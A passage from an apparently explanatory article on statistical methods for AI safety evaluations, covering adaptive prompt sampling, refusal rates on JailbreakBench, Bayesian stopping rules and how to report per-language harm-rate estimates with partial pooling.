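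On two sets of tasks for AI agents, the algorithm needed 43–44% fewer responses on average than testing all the prompts equally. On a set of comparisons between two chatbots, it needed less than half as many responses as equal testing. It made no significant difference on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a set of requests that models should refuse, when the threshold was a 95% refusal rate. GPT-4o-mini refused most of the prompts almost every time, and the algorithm used up its responses confirming that their refusal rates were above such a high threshold. With thresholds of 80% or lower, it needed 54–84% fewer responses than equal testing.

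Evaluators can use the same calculation to choose which language to test next. With a limit of 15% and a uniform prior for each language, the expected reduction in variance from one more prompt is about 20 times as large in the seventh language as in Swahili. It is almost zero in English, because 75 safe responses have already made a rate above 15% very unlikely.

Kher and colleagues don't set a formal stopping rule, but an evaluator can base one on the exceedance probability. Suppose a language passes when the probability that its rate exceeds 15% drops below 5%, using only its own results and a uniform prior. The number of prompts needed depends on how many responses have been unsafe:

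| Unsafe responses | Prompts needed to pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18 |
| 1 | 29 |
| 2 | 39 |

The seventh language would pass after 13 more safe responses in a row. If its true harm rate were 7.8%, it would have about a 61% chance of passing by the 39th prompt, so even a language with an ordinary harm rate may need more testing.

Checking the results repeatedly gives a language more chances to pass by luck. A language with a true rate of exactly 15% has a 5% chance of passing after 18 prompts, but a 10% chance of passing at one of the three points in the table. The Bayesian probability remains valid if the evaluator stops early, as long as the prior is reasonable, but a Wilson interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance. The evaluator should therefore write down the rule and the maximum number of prompts before testing, and simulate how often the rule would pass a dangerous language.

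### A report line for the seventh language

A report should show how much of each estimate comes from other languages. In partial pooling, this share is 1 − *w*, which is 57% for each of the six original languages and 95% for the seventh. Reporting only the average over all seven, 63%, would hide how little of the seventh language's estimate comes from its own results. For this reason, Lee recommends reporting both the average reliability of the estimates and how much it varies between groups.

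For the seventh language, the report line could read:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts tested | 5, with no unsafe responses |
| Direct estimate | 0% (95% Wilson interval 0–43%) |
| Borrowed estimate, partial pooling | 7.4% (95% model interval 2.3–12.5%) |
| Share borrowed | 95% |
| Estimate if clustered with English | 0% (0 of 80) |
| Estimate if clustered with the other five | 9.2% (35 of 380) |
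| Chance of a rate above 15% | Almost zero to 10% with borrowing, depending on the model; 38% without |
| Decision | Test more. Until then, publish only as a model-based prediction. |

Five prompts are too few to publish the direct estimate as a finding. The borrowed estimate could appear as a model-based prediction if the method had passed hide-and-recover tests on similar languages and if other reasonable groupings and priors led to the same decision. But here, with a 5% cutoff, some of those choices would lead to flagging the language and others to clearing it. Another 45 prompts would bring the total to 50, which is about enough to tell a 5% rate from a 20% rate. The extra testing would be a small burden compared with the harm of missing a dangerous language.

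Swahili has 75 prompts, which is enough to publish its direct estimate of 10.7% alongside the interval of 5.5% to 19.7% and the partially pooled estimate of 9.0%. The same line should include the caveats that one small classifier judged the responses and that no Swahili speaker checked the translations. Gaikwad warns against relying on any single percentage in the table and recommends that benchmark releases list the languages and settings they leave out. The report should therefore include a row marked "not tested" for any language with no results.
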